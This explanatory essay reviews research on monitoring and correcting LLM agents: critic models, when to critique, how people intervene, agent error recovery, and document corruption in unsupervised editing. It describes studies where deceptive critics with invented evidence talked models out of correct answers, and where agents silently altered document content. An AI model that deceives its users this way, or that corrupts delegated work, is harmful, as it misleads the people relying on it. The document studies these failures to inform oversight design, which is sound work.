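Other tests support the design more clearly. Gemma completed 69.0% of AppWorld tasks alone and 73.4% with the offline monitor, but only 69.3% with an otherwise identical monitor that had learned to predict failure. The difference was smaller online, where Gemma completed 73.6% with the monitor and 72.5% with the failure-predicting version. Raising the harm budget to 100%, so that the monitor steered almost every run, reduced the gain in nine of the 12 settings.

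Setting up VoS takes a lot of computation because someone has to rerun the agent from every step to produce the training data, and again for each new benchmark or agent. It also needs the probabilities the agent assigns to its text, which Li and colleagues could get only from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. When they used the agent's stated confidence instead, the monitor kept at most about a third of its gain on AppWorld. Gemma claimed complete confidence at 86% of its steps.

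### Critique on the plan or at the end

A simpler way to limit disruption is to let the agent finish before the critic comments. *HeurekaBench* (Panigrahi, Videnović and Brbić, 2026) compared a critic that reviews the agent's initial plan with one that reviews its finished analysis. The agent, Biomni, answered 50 open-ended biology questions by analysing data from published experiments. GPT-4o scored its answers from 1 to 5 against the published findings.

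With GPT-OSS-120B as the agent's model, the average score over three runs was 2.08 without a critic, 2.40 with a critic at the end and 1.92 with a critic on the plan. With Qwen3-235B, the average fell from 1.85 without a critic to 1.73 with one at the end and 1.56 with one on the plan. The next table groups the questions from a single run by how well the agent did without a critic.

| Model and original score | Questions | No critic | Critic on plan | Critic at end |
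|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, above 4 | 4 | 4.55 | 2.00 | 4.85 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, above 2 and up to 4 | 16 | 2.79 | 2.44 | 2.98 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, 2 or below | 30 | 1.32 | 1.62 | 1.91 |
| Qwen3-235B, above 4 | 4 | 4.67 | 3.15 | 3.64 |
| Qwen3-235B, above 2 and up to 4 | 13 | 2.66 | 1.92 | 2.09 |
| Qwen3-235B, 2 or below | 33 | 1.20 | 1.35 | 1.48 |

Critique helped weak answers in both positions and tended to hurt stronger ones, except when GPT-OSS received it at the end. The break-even formula predicts this pattern, but chance could produce some of it. Even without a critic, an answer that scored well partly by luck will tend to score lower on a second attempt, and an unlucky one will tend to score higher. Each top group also had only four questions. Averaging over all 50 questions avoids the problem of lucky and unlucky first scores, and on that measure both models did better with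 critique at the end.

A critic can check the results of a finished analysis, but at the planning stage it can do little more than suggest a different approach, and the agent may abandon a good one to follow it.

### Giving up a right answer

An agent can also abandon a correct answer just because a critic says it is wrong. Ming, Ke and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Helpful Agent Meets Deceptive Judge* by having a model answer a question, receive criticism and answer again. They told the model to assess the criticism carefully and revise its answer only if warranted. One type of critic objected to every answer, and another objected only to correct ones.

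On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 96.5% to 76.0% after messages that expressed doubt without giving reasons. It fell to 54.6% when the critic objected to every answer and backed its objections with invented studies and statistics.

That critic prompted GPT-4o to correct 58% of its wrong answers, but the version that targeted only right answers made GPT-4o abandon about 45% of them. Only 3.5% of GPT-4o's initial answers were wrong, so the break-even formula gives 0.035 × 0.58 − 0.965 × 0.455, a loss of about 42 points, which matches the measured fall.

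Models trained to reason step by step were more resistant to bad critique. With the same invented evidence against every answer, o4-mini's accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.4%. It was also steadier over four rounds of criticism, while GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-32B often switched back and forth between right and wrong answers. But on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to, a more conversational style of criticism lowered o4-mini's accuracy from 91.3% to 77.5%.

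Real evidence can mislead a model more than invented evidence. In one question, the model had to choose which product can be made from petroleum. The expected answer was plastic bottles, but the critic cited web pages saying that aluminium smelters use a material made from crude oil. Critics with evidence like this cut the accuracy of most of the models by more than half. Ming and colleagues kept only questions where an AI search had repeatedly found support for another answer, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary critique would mislead an agent.

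These experiments used question answering rather than long tasks with tools, and the newest models were from April 2025. Current models may well be harder to talk out of a right answer. But the more recent agents that Li and colleagues tested still turned some successful runs into failures after receiving advice, even when the advice wasn't designed to deceive them.

### When the critic and agent share a blind spot

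Developers often use the same model as both agent and critic. This is convenient, but a critic is least useful when it makes the same mistakes as the agent. If the flight agent treats a Boston arrival time as Seattle time, a critic built on the same model may do the same and approve the booking.

Suppose an agent gets 30% of tasks wrong, and its critic overlooks 20% of those errors. Then 6% of all tasks end with an approved mistake. If the critic overlooks 80% of the errors because it misunderstands the tasks in the same way as the agent, that share rises to 24%. Testing that critic on another model's mistakes could make it look much better at catching this agent's errors than it is.

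Zheng, Jing and colleagues (2024), in *An Actor-Critic Approach to Boosting Text-to-SQL Large Language Model*, provide a way to work out the effect on final accuracy. In their system, a model turns a question into a database query, and a critic, usually the same model, accepts or rejects it. After a rejection, the model writes a new query. If p is the probability that a query is correct, q the probability that the critic accepts a wrong one and s the probability that it rejects a correct one, then with unlimited attempts the probability of a correct final query is

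p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)q]

Suppose an agent's answers are correct 70% of the time (p), and a critic rejects 10% of the correct answers (s) and accepts 20% of the wrong ones (q). Accuracy among the accepted answers is then 91%. If shared errors raise q to 80%, accuracy is only 72%, and at 90% the critic doesn't improve accuracy at all.

The critic improves accuracy whenever it accepts correct queries more often than wrong ones, however good the agent is. This differs from the earlier break-even condition because a false alarm only makes the agent try again, and a strong agent will probably succeed again. But the formula assumes that every attempt has the same, independent chance of being correct, and an agent that misunderstands a question will often misunderstand it again on the next attempt. Zheng and colleagues confirmed the formula with simulations that make the same assumption,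 which verifies the algebra but doesn't show how real models behave.

Their experiments with eleven models did show consistent improvements. One reason may be that the software also ran each query against the database and rejected any that produced an error. A check like this doesn't depend on the model's judgment, but it can't catch a query that runs without error and answers the wrong question.

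Results from the other systems are mixed. As the previous section showed, Kimi K3 did badly as its own critic on MuSiQue, while SAG did well with one model in both roles. In Li and colleagues' tests with Gemma, the stronger outside model helped about as much as a critic built on Gemma, but less than memory-based guidance did. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of shared errors, because the critics also differed in ability or in the kind of advice they gave.

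Using a different, more capable model as the critic can make bad critique more harmful. When Ming and colleagues had Qwen2.5-32B write misleading criticism of its own ARC-Challenge answers, backed by invented evidence, its accuracy fell from 95.3% to 68.0%. When GPT-4.1 wrote the criticism instead, accuracy fell to 60.4%, probably because the stronger model's objections were more convincing. Developers can test a critic on the agent's own finished runs by counting how many failures it approves and how many successes the agent abandons after its criticism.

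## How people correct a running agent

The traveller can correct the agent by clicking a button, typing a sentence or making the booking herself. Each gives the agent different information.

### From a click to a takeover

Suppose the agent is about to book the 11 pm flight. The user's simplest correction is to refuse without giving a reason. That is enough here because there are only three flights on the list and the 3 pm flight is over her limit, which leaves only the 11 am one. But the agent could make the same mistake on her return trip.

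Approval tells the agent even less. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information if both answers are equally likely. If 97% of the answers are "yes", the average answer carries only

−0.97 log₂ 0.97 − 0.03 log₂ 0.03 ≈ 0.19 bits

and most of that comes from the rare refusals.

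Answering the agent's question takes slightly more effort, and what the agent learns depends on how well it asks. Suppose a user wants to avoid flying at night. If the agent asks "Would you prefer a direct flight or one with a stop?", she will probably say "direct" and end up on the night flight. If it asks her to choose between a direct flight at 11 pm and a one-stop flight at 11 am, she will pick the one-stop flight. The agent then knows which flight to book, but not whether she chose it for its departure time.

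A stated preference, such as "No night flights, please", gives the reason for the correction and applies to flights the agent hasn't found yet. Its limits are still unclear. The user may or may not count a 9 pm departure as a night flight, and she might accept a night flight if it saved her $200.

The agent also has to act on the user's corrections. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) had a simulated user send agents a message partway through 165 web tasks. The message added a requirement, corrected a mistake in the request or withdrew a detail, and the agent couldn't get the right result without using it. Claude Opus 4.5, the best of six models, completed 55% of the tasks after an added requirement. Some of the failures probably occurred because the tasks were difficult rather than because the agent was interrupted.

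People sometimes interrupt an agent without adding any information. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real conversations with coding agents, describes a user who asked for a change to a README file. When the agent started running installation commands, the user stopped it and repeated the request word for word. An agent can infer from this that it strayed from the request, but not why it did.

Editing the plan takes more thought because she has to read it first, but one edit, such as "daytime only", can guide several later steps. That edit doesn't specify what the agent should give up if no daytime flight costs less than $400, so the agent may have to ask her.

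She can also replace an action by changing the selected flight to the 11 am one and letting the agent continue. The agent still has to guess her reason, but a second replacement can narrow the possibilities. If she later swapped an overnight one-stop flight for a direct daytime flight, the agent could rule out that she likes layovers.

Taking over requires the most effort from the user and can teach the agent the least. She may take over because she has lost patience or because the site has shown a captcha that the agent couldn't solve. If she books on her phone, the agent may not even know that the task is finished. Researchers miss such cases too. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 coding sessions, counts only the problems that developers pointed out to the agent, because mistakes that they fixed themselves without telling it don't appear in the logs.

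### Why people step in

Guo and colleagues asked 20 people, aged 20 to 30, to do 20 web tasks each with an agent built on GPT-4o. Ten were standard tasks, such as finding a round trip from Phoenix to Miami for at most $2,000, and participants chose the other ten. The agent highlighted each action on the page before taking it. Participants could let it continue, pause it or take control, and the software recorded who did what and when.

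In the 400 runs, participants took an average of 1.6 out of 8.7 steps on the standard tasks and 0.9 out of 7.0 on their own tasks. At those rates, they would have taken about 500 actions in total, but the paper reports 1,476, so the exact amount of intervention is uncertain.

Participants gave three main kinds of reason for stepping in:

- **The agent had made a mistake or got stuck.** In one case it chose a location filter before it had finished searching for the product. In others it repeated an action that didn't work.
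- **The agent was going against their preferences.** Sometimes it had overlooked a stated requirement, such as shoes under $100. Sometimes they hadn't stated the preference at all.
- **The website was too difficult for the agent.** Participants helped with drop-down menus and captchas. Some also took over before anything had gone wrong, to prevent a mistake they might not be able to undo.

Guo and colleagues don't say how common each reason was. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers about coding agents, found that 57% watched the agent's output and intervened when necessary. The most common reason, which 65% gave, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. Another 54% cited a wrong or overcomplicated approach, and 51% said the agent had changed more than they asked. All three are disagreements about what the task requires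 or how to approach it, which a critic may miss if it reads the request the same way the agent does.

### Differences between people

Guo and colleagues also grouped their participants by how often they intervened, how much they did, how late they did it and whether they gave control back. A clustering algorithm, which puts people with similar measurements together, produced four patterns:

- **Hands-off** users almost never intervened.
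- **Collaborative** users stepped in selectively and fairly early, then returned control to the agent.
- **Hands-on** users intervened often, did a lot of the work and passed control back and forth.
- **Takeover** users intervened rarely and late, then usually finished the task themselves.

The researchers set the algorithm to find four groups, and 20 people is a small sample, so a larger study might find different types. Even so, the differences affect how an agent should interpret silence. A hands-on traveller who watches the agent select a night flight and says nothing may well be happy with it, whereas a hands-off traveller who says nothing may not have looked.

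Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026), in *Delegating or Doing?*, found large individual differences when people could either do work themselves or hand it to an assistant. They gave 73 students 16 small tasks in a web application, such as editing a post or deleting a user. One group had no assistant, another could use one freely, and a third was told to rely on it as much as possible.

Differences between students accounted for about half the variation in how many messages they sent to the assistant. The type of job had no clear effect. Students sent about 0.39 messages per job for both deletions and lookups. This is a crude measure of delegation, because one message can hand over a whole job and a careful user may send several. Still, the result gives designers little reason to expect that people will carry out destructive actions themselves.

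The assistant also reduced clicks without measurably reducing time. People told to rely on it averaged 5.7 clicks and 47 seconds per job, compared with 10.0 clicks and 48 seconds for people without an assistant.

### Predicting an intervention

An agent that could predict when its user was about to step in could pause at that moment and leave the user alone otherwise. Guo and colleagues trained models to predict these interventions from the run so far, the current page and the agent's proposed action. The table shows results for some of these models on 251 test steps, 37 of which were interventions.

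| Predictor | Interventions caught | Predicted interventions that were correct | Steps classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict an intervention | 100% | 14.7% | 14.7% |
| Never predict one | 0% | none made | 85.3% |
| GPT-4o, no examples | 21.6% | 18.2% | 74.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, two examples and reasoning | 56.8% | 22.1% | 64.1% |
| Gemma 27B, fine-tuned | 21.6% | 50.0% | 85.3% |

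Fine-tuned Gemma caught 8 of the 37 interventions and raised 8 false alarms. It was no more accurate than a rule that never predicts an intervention. Guo and colleagues report that training improved accuracy by 61 to 63%, but these are percentage-point gains over two untrained models that classified only 24% and 18% of steps correctly. Gemini caught more interventions but also raised many more false alarms.

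Users still liked the agent better when it used predictions of this kind. Guo and colleagues changed the agent to ask for input only when an intervention seemed likely, and tested it with 16 people, four of whom had taken part in the original study. The changed agent's ratings on six questions about effort, control and usefulness were on average 36.8% better than the original's. The average rating for whether the agent helped users finish faster rose from 4.05 to 5.25 out of 7.

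Most of these people had never used the original agent, and the comparison covers their opinions rather than how well the tasks turned out. They may also have liked getting fewer prompts rather than the predictions themselves, because a model that rarely predicts an intervention removes most of the prompts. Testing an agent that asked just as rarely, but at random moments, would separate the two explanations.

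### Stepping in at once or waiting

A person who sees an agent make a mistake doesn't always need to act, because the agent may fix it. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which an agent looking for a flight typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field. It noticed the problem at the next step and reopened the airline's site three steps later.

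Duan and colleagues examined 1,259 recorded agent runs on browser and desktop tasks. Two language models marked the errors, and three researchers checked every label. The agents recovered from 725 of the 1,403 errors (52%) without help. The rate was 55% on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop and browser tasks, and 33% on a separate set of web tasks. The median recovery took two steps on OSWorld and three on the web tasks, but the slowest took 78. Newer agents may need less help, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from 66% of its OSWorld errors, compared with 46% for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

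What does this imply for someone who is watching? Let c be the cost of interrupting, d the cost of letting the error stand for a few steps, and s the probability that the agent fixes it in that time. Stepping in at once costs c. Waiting costs d, plus c if the error is still there afterwards, so its expected cost is d + (1 − s)c. Waiting is therefore better when

d < s · c

If the recoveries with unknown timing followed the same pattern as the rest, at least half of the 55% that recovered on OSWorld did so within two steps, so s is at least 27% for a two-step wait. Waiting two steps is therefore worthwhile if it is less than about a quarter as bad as interrupting, which will often be true when the agent mistypes a search.

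Waiting longer is harder to justify because the agent is less likely to fix the errors that remain. If it eventually fixes 55% of errors and has fixed 27% after two steps, the chance that it will fix a remaining error is (0.55 − 0.27) / (1 − 0.27), or about 38%. On the web tasks, the same calculation gives about 20% after three steps. For small, reversible mistakes, it is reasonable to intervene if the agent hasn't fixed them within two or three steps.

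The person needs to check back on the agent because a single unrepaired error can be enough to ruin a task. Agents completed 60% of the tasks where they recovered from every error, 18% where they recovered from only some, and 21% where they recovered from none. Easier tasks probably explain part of this difference.

Duan and colleagues also trained a system to predict which errors an agent wouldn't fix. It identified 59% to 75% of them, depending on the agent, and about 70% of its warnings were correct. They didn't test whether intervening after a warning improved the results.

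### Errors that cannot wait

These recovery rates don't distinguish reversible mistakes from irreversible ones. If the agent's next click buys a non-refundable ticket, d includes the price of the ticket, and even a high chance of recovery doesn't justify waiting until after the click to step in.

Errors that the agent has no way of noticing also need prompt correction. If a traveller hasn't said that she dislikes night flights, s is close to zero however long she waits. Duan and colleagues studied agents on benchmark tasks, where there was no user who had forgotten to mention something.

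The third urgent case is a misunderstanding of the goal, because it can misdirect everything that follows. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly a clarification loses its value. They removed a piece of information from each task and supplied it after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the expected run. The table gives the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded. MCP-Atlas contains short tasks that use software tools, and SWE-Bench Pro contains real programming problems. "Input" means information about which data to use, and "constraint" means a rule or limit.

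| Missing information | Never supplied | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Supplied at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 40% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 80% |
| MCP-Atlas, input | 33% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 57% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 46% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 83% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 63% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 83% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, constraint | 56% | 81% | 74% | 74% | 74% | 68% | 81% |

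On MCP-Atlas, clarifying the goal helped a lot at the start of the run but very little by the middle. On the programming problems, it still helped near the end. Gulati and colleagues claim that a clarification after the midpoint is worse than none, but most of their figures don't support this. Each row is based on only 18 to 31 combinations of task and model, so small differences between columns mean little.

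The traveller should therefore correct the goal first. If she wants a refund instead of a new flight, she should interrupt before the agent starts searching. She can wait to choose a payment card until the agent is ready to book.

### Who starts the exchange

When the person has to start the exchange, she has to keep watching the agent. In Guo and colleagues' standard tasks, participants spent an average of 24 seconds acting and the agent spent 93. A participant who wanted to catch every mistake had to watch for all 117 seconds, which may be why participants weren't sure that the agent saved them any time.

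If a person leaves it to the agent to ask for input, she can do something else until it does. *LHAW* (2026), a study of agents with incomplete instructions, lists three drawbacks of questions: they break the person's concentration, they hold up the work until she replies, and too many of them make her trust the agent less. She also relies on the agent to notice when it is missing information.

In tests by Gulati and colleagues, agents were not good at asking for clarification at the right time. Three models each ran 100 sessions of simulated office tasks with missing information, and had a tool for asking the user questions. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average at the halfway point, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Some of the missing details were harmless, so even a perfect agent wouldn't have asked every time. But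 when the goal was unclear, the questions tended to come too late, judging by the MCP-Atlas results.

In practice, people use a mix of both arrangements. CFA UK, a society for investment professionals, published a summary of Anthropic's research on Claude Code, the coding agent mentioned above. On the most complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it. New users let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, so they had moved from checking every action to watching for problems.

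In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 65% of developers wanted the agent to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous. The first request is easier to meet, because software can apply a fixed rule about which files or actions are sensitive, whereas the agent has to recognise an ambiguity for itself. A fixed rule could also help the traveller. If the agent always paused before payment and showed her the departure time, she could notice that the flight was at night even if the agent hadn't recognised the ambiguity.

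## How much light correction improves delegated work

"No night flights, please" is a light correction because the traveller can type it in seconds and would need only a few like it in a run. The value of such corrections depends on how badly the work goes without them, so we should first look at work that nobody corrects.

### Long editing jobs with nobody checking

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, had 19 models carry out long editing jobs without human oversight. Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 professional domains, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. Each domain has about six work environments, each containing a real document from the internet, five to ten editing tasks and some related files the model doesn't need.

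Grading an edited document usually requires a correct version to compare it with. Laban and colleagues avoid needing one by pairing every edit with its reverse. In one case, the model splits a non-profit's accounts into a separate file for each type of expense. It then merges the files back in date order in a fresh session. If it does both jobs perfectly, the result matches the original.

Ten of these round trips make a workflow of 20 edits. The score after k edits is

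RS@k = sim(s, ŝₖ)

where s is the original document, ŝₖ is the document after k edits, and sim measures how similar they are, from 0 to 1. Software for each domain compares the parts that matter. For a recipe, the ingredients and the steps each count for 40% of the score and the tips for 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score a lot, but rewriting it as 0.2 kg makes no difference.

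The table shows the three strongest models and, for comparison, the older GPT-4o. A critical failure is a round trip that lowers the score by at least 10 points.

| Model | Score after 2 edits | After 10 | After 20 | Workflows with a critical failure | Share of loss from critical failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 38.1% | 86.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% | 49.7% | 86.1% |
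| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 55.2% | 80.9% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% | 96.4% | 95.7% |

By this measure, the three strongest models lost an average of 25% of the content, and the average across all 19 models was 50%. Losses varied widely between documents, so 25% wasn't the typical loss. About half of Claude's workflows had no critical failure, while others lost 10 to 30 points or more in a single round trip.

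The stronger models' errors may also be harder to notice. When weaker models made errors, they mostly left content out, whereas frontier models mostly kept the content but got it wrong. A treasurer would probably notice a missing page of expenses sooner than a changed amount.

The damage depended heavily on the material. GPT-5.4 scored 91.4% after 20 edits to documents of about 1,000 tokens, but 59.9% when the documents had 10,000 tokens. Removing the irrelevant files raised GPT-5.4's main score from 71.5% to 77.8%. Python code was the only domain where most models kept at least 98% of the content, and Gemini reached that level in 11 of the 52 domains.

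In the main test, the models received all the files at once and wrote out the new versions in a single reply, so they weren't really agents. Laban and colleagues also gave four GPT models tools to read and write files and run code. All four did worse with the tools, by 3 points for GPT-5.4 and 6 points on average. They still rewrote many files by hand instead of editing them with code, and they had to read two to five times as much text.

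These tools were basic. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, published after the paper attracted attention, calls the benchmark a stress test and notes that it doesn't measure task success or user satisfaction. Products often add checks between steps, which should prevent some of the damage, but the research team gives no figures.

Stronger models have been released since GPT-5.4 came out in March 2026, and how they would score on DELEGATE-52 is unknown. Progress had been fast until then, with only 16 months between the versions of GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 in the table. But newer models still struggle with other kinds of professional work. In *APEX-Accounting* (2026), Claude Fable 5 met about 56% of the grading criteria for accounting tasks but passed only about 10% of the tasks on a single attempt. On GDP.xlsx, a separate test of professional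 spreadsheet work reported on the page for Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, the best model, Gemini 4 Neon, scored 43.1%. These tests measure whether a model can do difficult work rather than whether it damages a document, so they don't update the 25% figure, but they suggest that people still have good reason to check what they delegate.

### What a few corrections could save

Because most of the damage comes from a few large failures, a few corrections could in principle prevent most of it. Let L be the number of points lost without oversight, c the share of the loss that comes from critical failures, and d the share of that damage which a person notices and gets the model to undo. The remaining loss is

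L(1 − cd)

For Claude, the loss L is 26.9 points and c is 0.861. A person who caught everything would reduce the loss to 3.7 points, and one who caught half would reduce it to about 15. Laban and colleagues didn't test this, and a model that has failed at an edit may well fail again.

Noticing a failure is harder than correcting it. Half of Claude's workflows had no critical failure, but the user wouldn't know that without checking. Reading several thousand words after every edit is not light work, even if the correction is only "You dropped the March expenses." If the accounts balanced before the edit and the totals differ afterwards, a simple software check could show the treasurer where to look.

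### Magentic-UI's simulated users

Magentic-UI, Microsoft's research prototype, tries to limit the effort people spend helping an agent by asking for help at three points: when the agent has a plan, when it gets stuck, and before it does something it might not be able to undo. A lead agent called the Orchestrator assigns each step to another agent that browses, writes code or handles files, and it can also assign steps to the user.

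The Orchestrator chooses which team member to use by reading a short description of each. The user's description says she can clarify the task or solve a captcha, but that the Orchestrator should do its best with the other agents before asking her. Mozannar and colleagues arrived at this wording through informal trial and error. They note that developers cannot determine from the data when the right moment to interrupt would have been.

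To measure the value of the user's help, they ran the system with GPT-4o agents on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of general assistant tasks. A language model without tools simulated the user. It gave feedback on the plan, answered requests for help, and supplied a final answer if the agents failed to produce one.

One version of this simulated user ran on o4-mini, a stronger model than the agents' GPT-4o. The other ran on GPT-4o but had extra information about each question, including a solution plan written by a person.

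| | Agents alone | User on a stronger model | User with side information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 30.3% | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Gain in percentage points | | 12.3 | 21.6 |
| Relative gain | | 41% | 71% |
| Questions on which the agents asked for help | | 4.3% | 10% |
| Requests per question when they asked | | 1.7 | 1.1 |

Mozannar and colleagues conclude that even lightweight feedback could greatly improve an agent's work. They also treat these gains as a minimum for what real people could add, because a person can interrupt whenever she likes, while the simulated user responded only when prompted.

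### Where the gain came from

The requests for help account for less than half of the gain. The agents asked the user with side information for help on 10% of the questions, so the requests could account for at most 10 of the 21.6 points, even if every answer turned a failure into a success. For the user on the stronger model, the limit is 4.3 of the 12.3 points. The rest must have come from feedback on the plan, final answers the user supplied, or chance.

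Those final answers are a serious problem for the result. The user with side information supplied the answer on 18% of the questions, and the solution plans often contained the correct answer. The researchers had told the simulated user not to give answers away, but it still leaked the correct answer in 6% of the cases where the agents produced a final answer, or about 5% of all questions. If every supplied or leaked answer was correct, and the agents would have failed on all of those questions without them, these answers would account for 23 points, more than the whole gain.

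That is the worst case, and the true share is probably smaller. Still, most people don't mean giving an agent the answer when they talk about correcting it.

The user on the stronger model had no solution plan to leak. But this comparison tests a better model advising a weaker one, so it is closer to the earlier experiments with critics than to human correction. Using the better model for the agents may work just as well. Magentic-UI scored 42.5% on GAIA's separate test questions with o4-mini powering the agents and no outside help. The two sets of questions may differ in difficulty, so the similarity between 42.5% and 42.6% is only suggestive.

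With 162 questions, each gain also has a margin of error of about 10 points, assuming the runs are independent samples. The 12.3-point gain is therefore probably real, but the true gain could be quite small.

The result with a simulated user is not, in general, a lower bound for real people. A real user can interrupt at any time, but she may also be busy, misread the plan or not know how to answer the question. The simulated user always replied, and in one version it had access to a worked solution.

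### Correcting and informing

The side-information experiment mixes two kinds of help. A person corrects the agent when she points out a mistake it could have found from what it already knew, such as choosing a $460 fare when the limit was $400. She informs it when she tells it something it didn't know, such as that she dislikes night flights. One sentence can do both. The difference matters because a critic can often correct the agent but can't tell it things only the person knows.

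Joint planning often helps by giving the agent information it lacks. In an example from Mozannar and colleagues, a user wants a charger for a Surface laptop. The agent plans to look on Amazon, but the user knows that only Microsoft's site officially sells the charger. The agent's reasoning is sound given what it knows, and a critic with the same information might approve the plan.

An experiment could separate the two by adding a third run, in which the agent receives all the user's information at the start and then works alone. Let A₀ be the success rate without help, Aᵢ the rate in this third run, and Aᵤ the rate with a user who has the same information but responds during the task. Then

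Aᵤ − A₀ = (Aᵢ − A₀) + (Aᵤ − Aᵢ)

The first bracket is the value of the information. The second is the value the user adds or loses by giving it in response to the agent's work. Mozannar and colleagues report only the sum of the two. Their side information wouldn't suit the third run, because an agent that had it could often copy the answer. Facts such as a budget or a preferred airline would work better.

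Gulati and colleagues tested clarification with a design similar to this one. On short tool-using tasks, agents that received the missing goal a tenth of the way through did almost as well as agents that had it from the start. The message contained only this information, so almost all the benefit came from it.

If users help mostly by providing information, a good form at the start could replace a lot of monitoring. The form would have to include the right questions, though, and showing the traveller a proposed flight may still be the easiest way to find out that she hates flying at night.

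### An experiment with real people

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested the effect of human involvement in a study of 248 people recruited online. Each person worked through six everyday tasks with an agent built on GPT-3.5-turbo. The agent wrote a plan and then turned each step into one simulated action, such as setting an alarm or booking a flight.

The researchers divided the participants into four groups of 60 to 64. One group had to accept both the plan and the actions. Another could edit the plan by adding, deleting, rewriting or splitting steps. The third couldn't edit the plan but could check each action and approve it, send written feedback or choose a different action. The last group could both edit the plan and check each action. Three of the six plans had flaws and three were correct.

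| Task | Agent's plan | No involvement | Plan only | Actions only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | flawed | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card bill | flawed | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| Book a TV repair | flawed | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Set alarms | correct | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Book flights | correct | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | correct | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
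| Average | | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

On average, involvement made no statistically significant difference to whether the task ended correctly. The effects on individual tasks are more informative.

Editing the plan helped with the currency exchange. The agent had put two transactions into one step, but the software carries out only one action per step, so the second transaction never happened. A participant could start fixing this with one click on "Split step", but only about 14 of the 121 people who could edit the plan got a correct result.

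Checking the agent's actions helped with the trip to Japan. The plan was fine, but the agent usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Participants who compared the itinerary with the request could reject it. Even so, more than three quarters of those who had control over the actions ended up with the wrong trip.

In the alarm-setting task, the agent's plan was already correct, and participants' edits made it worse. In the group that could edit only the plan, average plan quality fell from 5.0 to 4.3 on a five-point scale. Plan quality also fell in the flight, trip and TV repair tasks.

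The break-even formula for critics also applies to people. In the alarm task, the success rate fell from 95% to 75%, so participants must have spoiled at least 0.20 / 0.95, or 21%, of the runs that would have succeeded. In the trip task, checking the actions raised the success rate from 6% to 23%, so participants must have repaired at least 0.17 / 0.94, or 18%, of the runs that would have failed. People who repair 18% of failures and spoil 21% of successes help only an agent that succeeds less than about 46% of the time. This threshold is only an illustration, because the two rates come from different tasks and different kinds of involvement, but it shows why the same people could improve results on one task and worsen them on another.

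Many participants also didn't notice that anything was wrong. He and colleagues asked participants whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct result. Among those who couldn't edit the plans, 80% to 89% trusted the currency plan, which never worked for them. Being able to edit or check the agent's work didn't improve this judgement overall, and doing both made the task more mentally demanding.

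GPT-3.5-turbo was already an old model in 2025, and today's agents would probably make fewer of these mistakes. People would then have fewer errors to fix and more correct work that their changes could damage. But current agents may also write clearer plans that are easier to check.

A more basic limit is that the participants were handling requests that weren't their own. The flight request mentions a meeting "next Wednesday" and is for flights tomorrow. A real traveller would know whether tomorrow was that Wednesday, but the participants had only the text of the request. They could correct the agent's mistakes but had almost no information of their own to add. We can therefore learn little from the experiment about the value of telling an agent a preference like "No night flights, please".

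### Gain per correction

Dividing the gain in success by the number of corrections would give a simple measure of how much each one helps. The next table gives the figures for both experiments. For He and colleagues, the counts are averages over all participants who had that kind of control. They include steps added, deleted or split in the plan, and actions replaced or feedback written during execution, but not changes to the wording of a step.

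| Experiment | Success without help | Success with help | Recorded interventions per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mozannar and colleagues, user on a stronger model | 30.3% | 42.6% | 0.07 requests for help |
| Mozannar and colleagues, user with side information | 30.3% | 51.9% | 0.11 requests for help |
| He and colleagues, plan only | 54% | 47% | about 1.0 |
| He and colleagues, actions only | 54% | 53% | about 0.9 |
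| He and colleagues, both | 54% | 56% | about 1.9 |

For the user with side information, 21.6 points divided by 0.11 requests comes to 196 points per request, which is impossible because one answered request can rescue at most one task, or 100 points. The request count leaves out the feedback on plans and the final answers, which also required effort from the user, so it makes the help look far lighter than it was.

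In He and colleagues' experiment, people who could change both the plan and the actions intervened about twice per task and scored 2 points higher than the group with no control. That is about one point per intervention, and the difference is too small to distinguish from no effect. Of the other two groups, one did slightly worse than the group with no control and the other did clearly worse. These averages also combine useful interventions, such as splitting the currency step, with harmful ones, such as most changes to the alarm plan.

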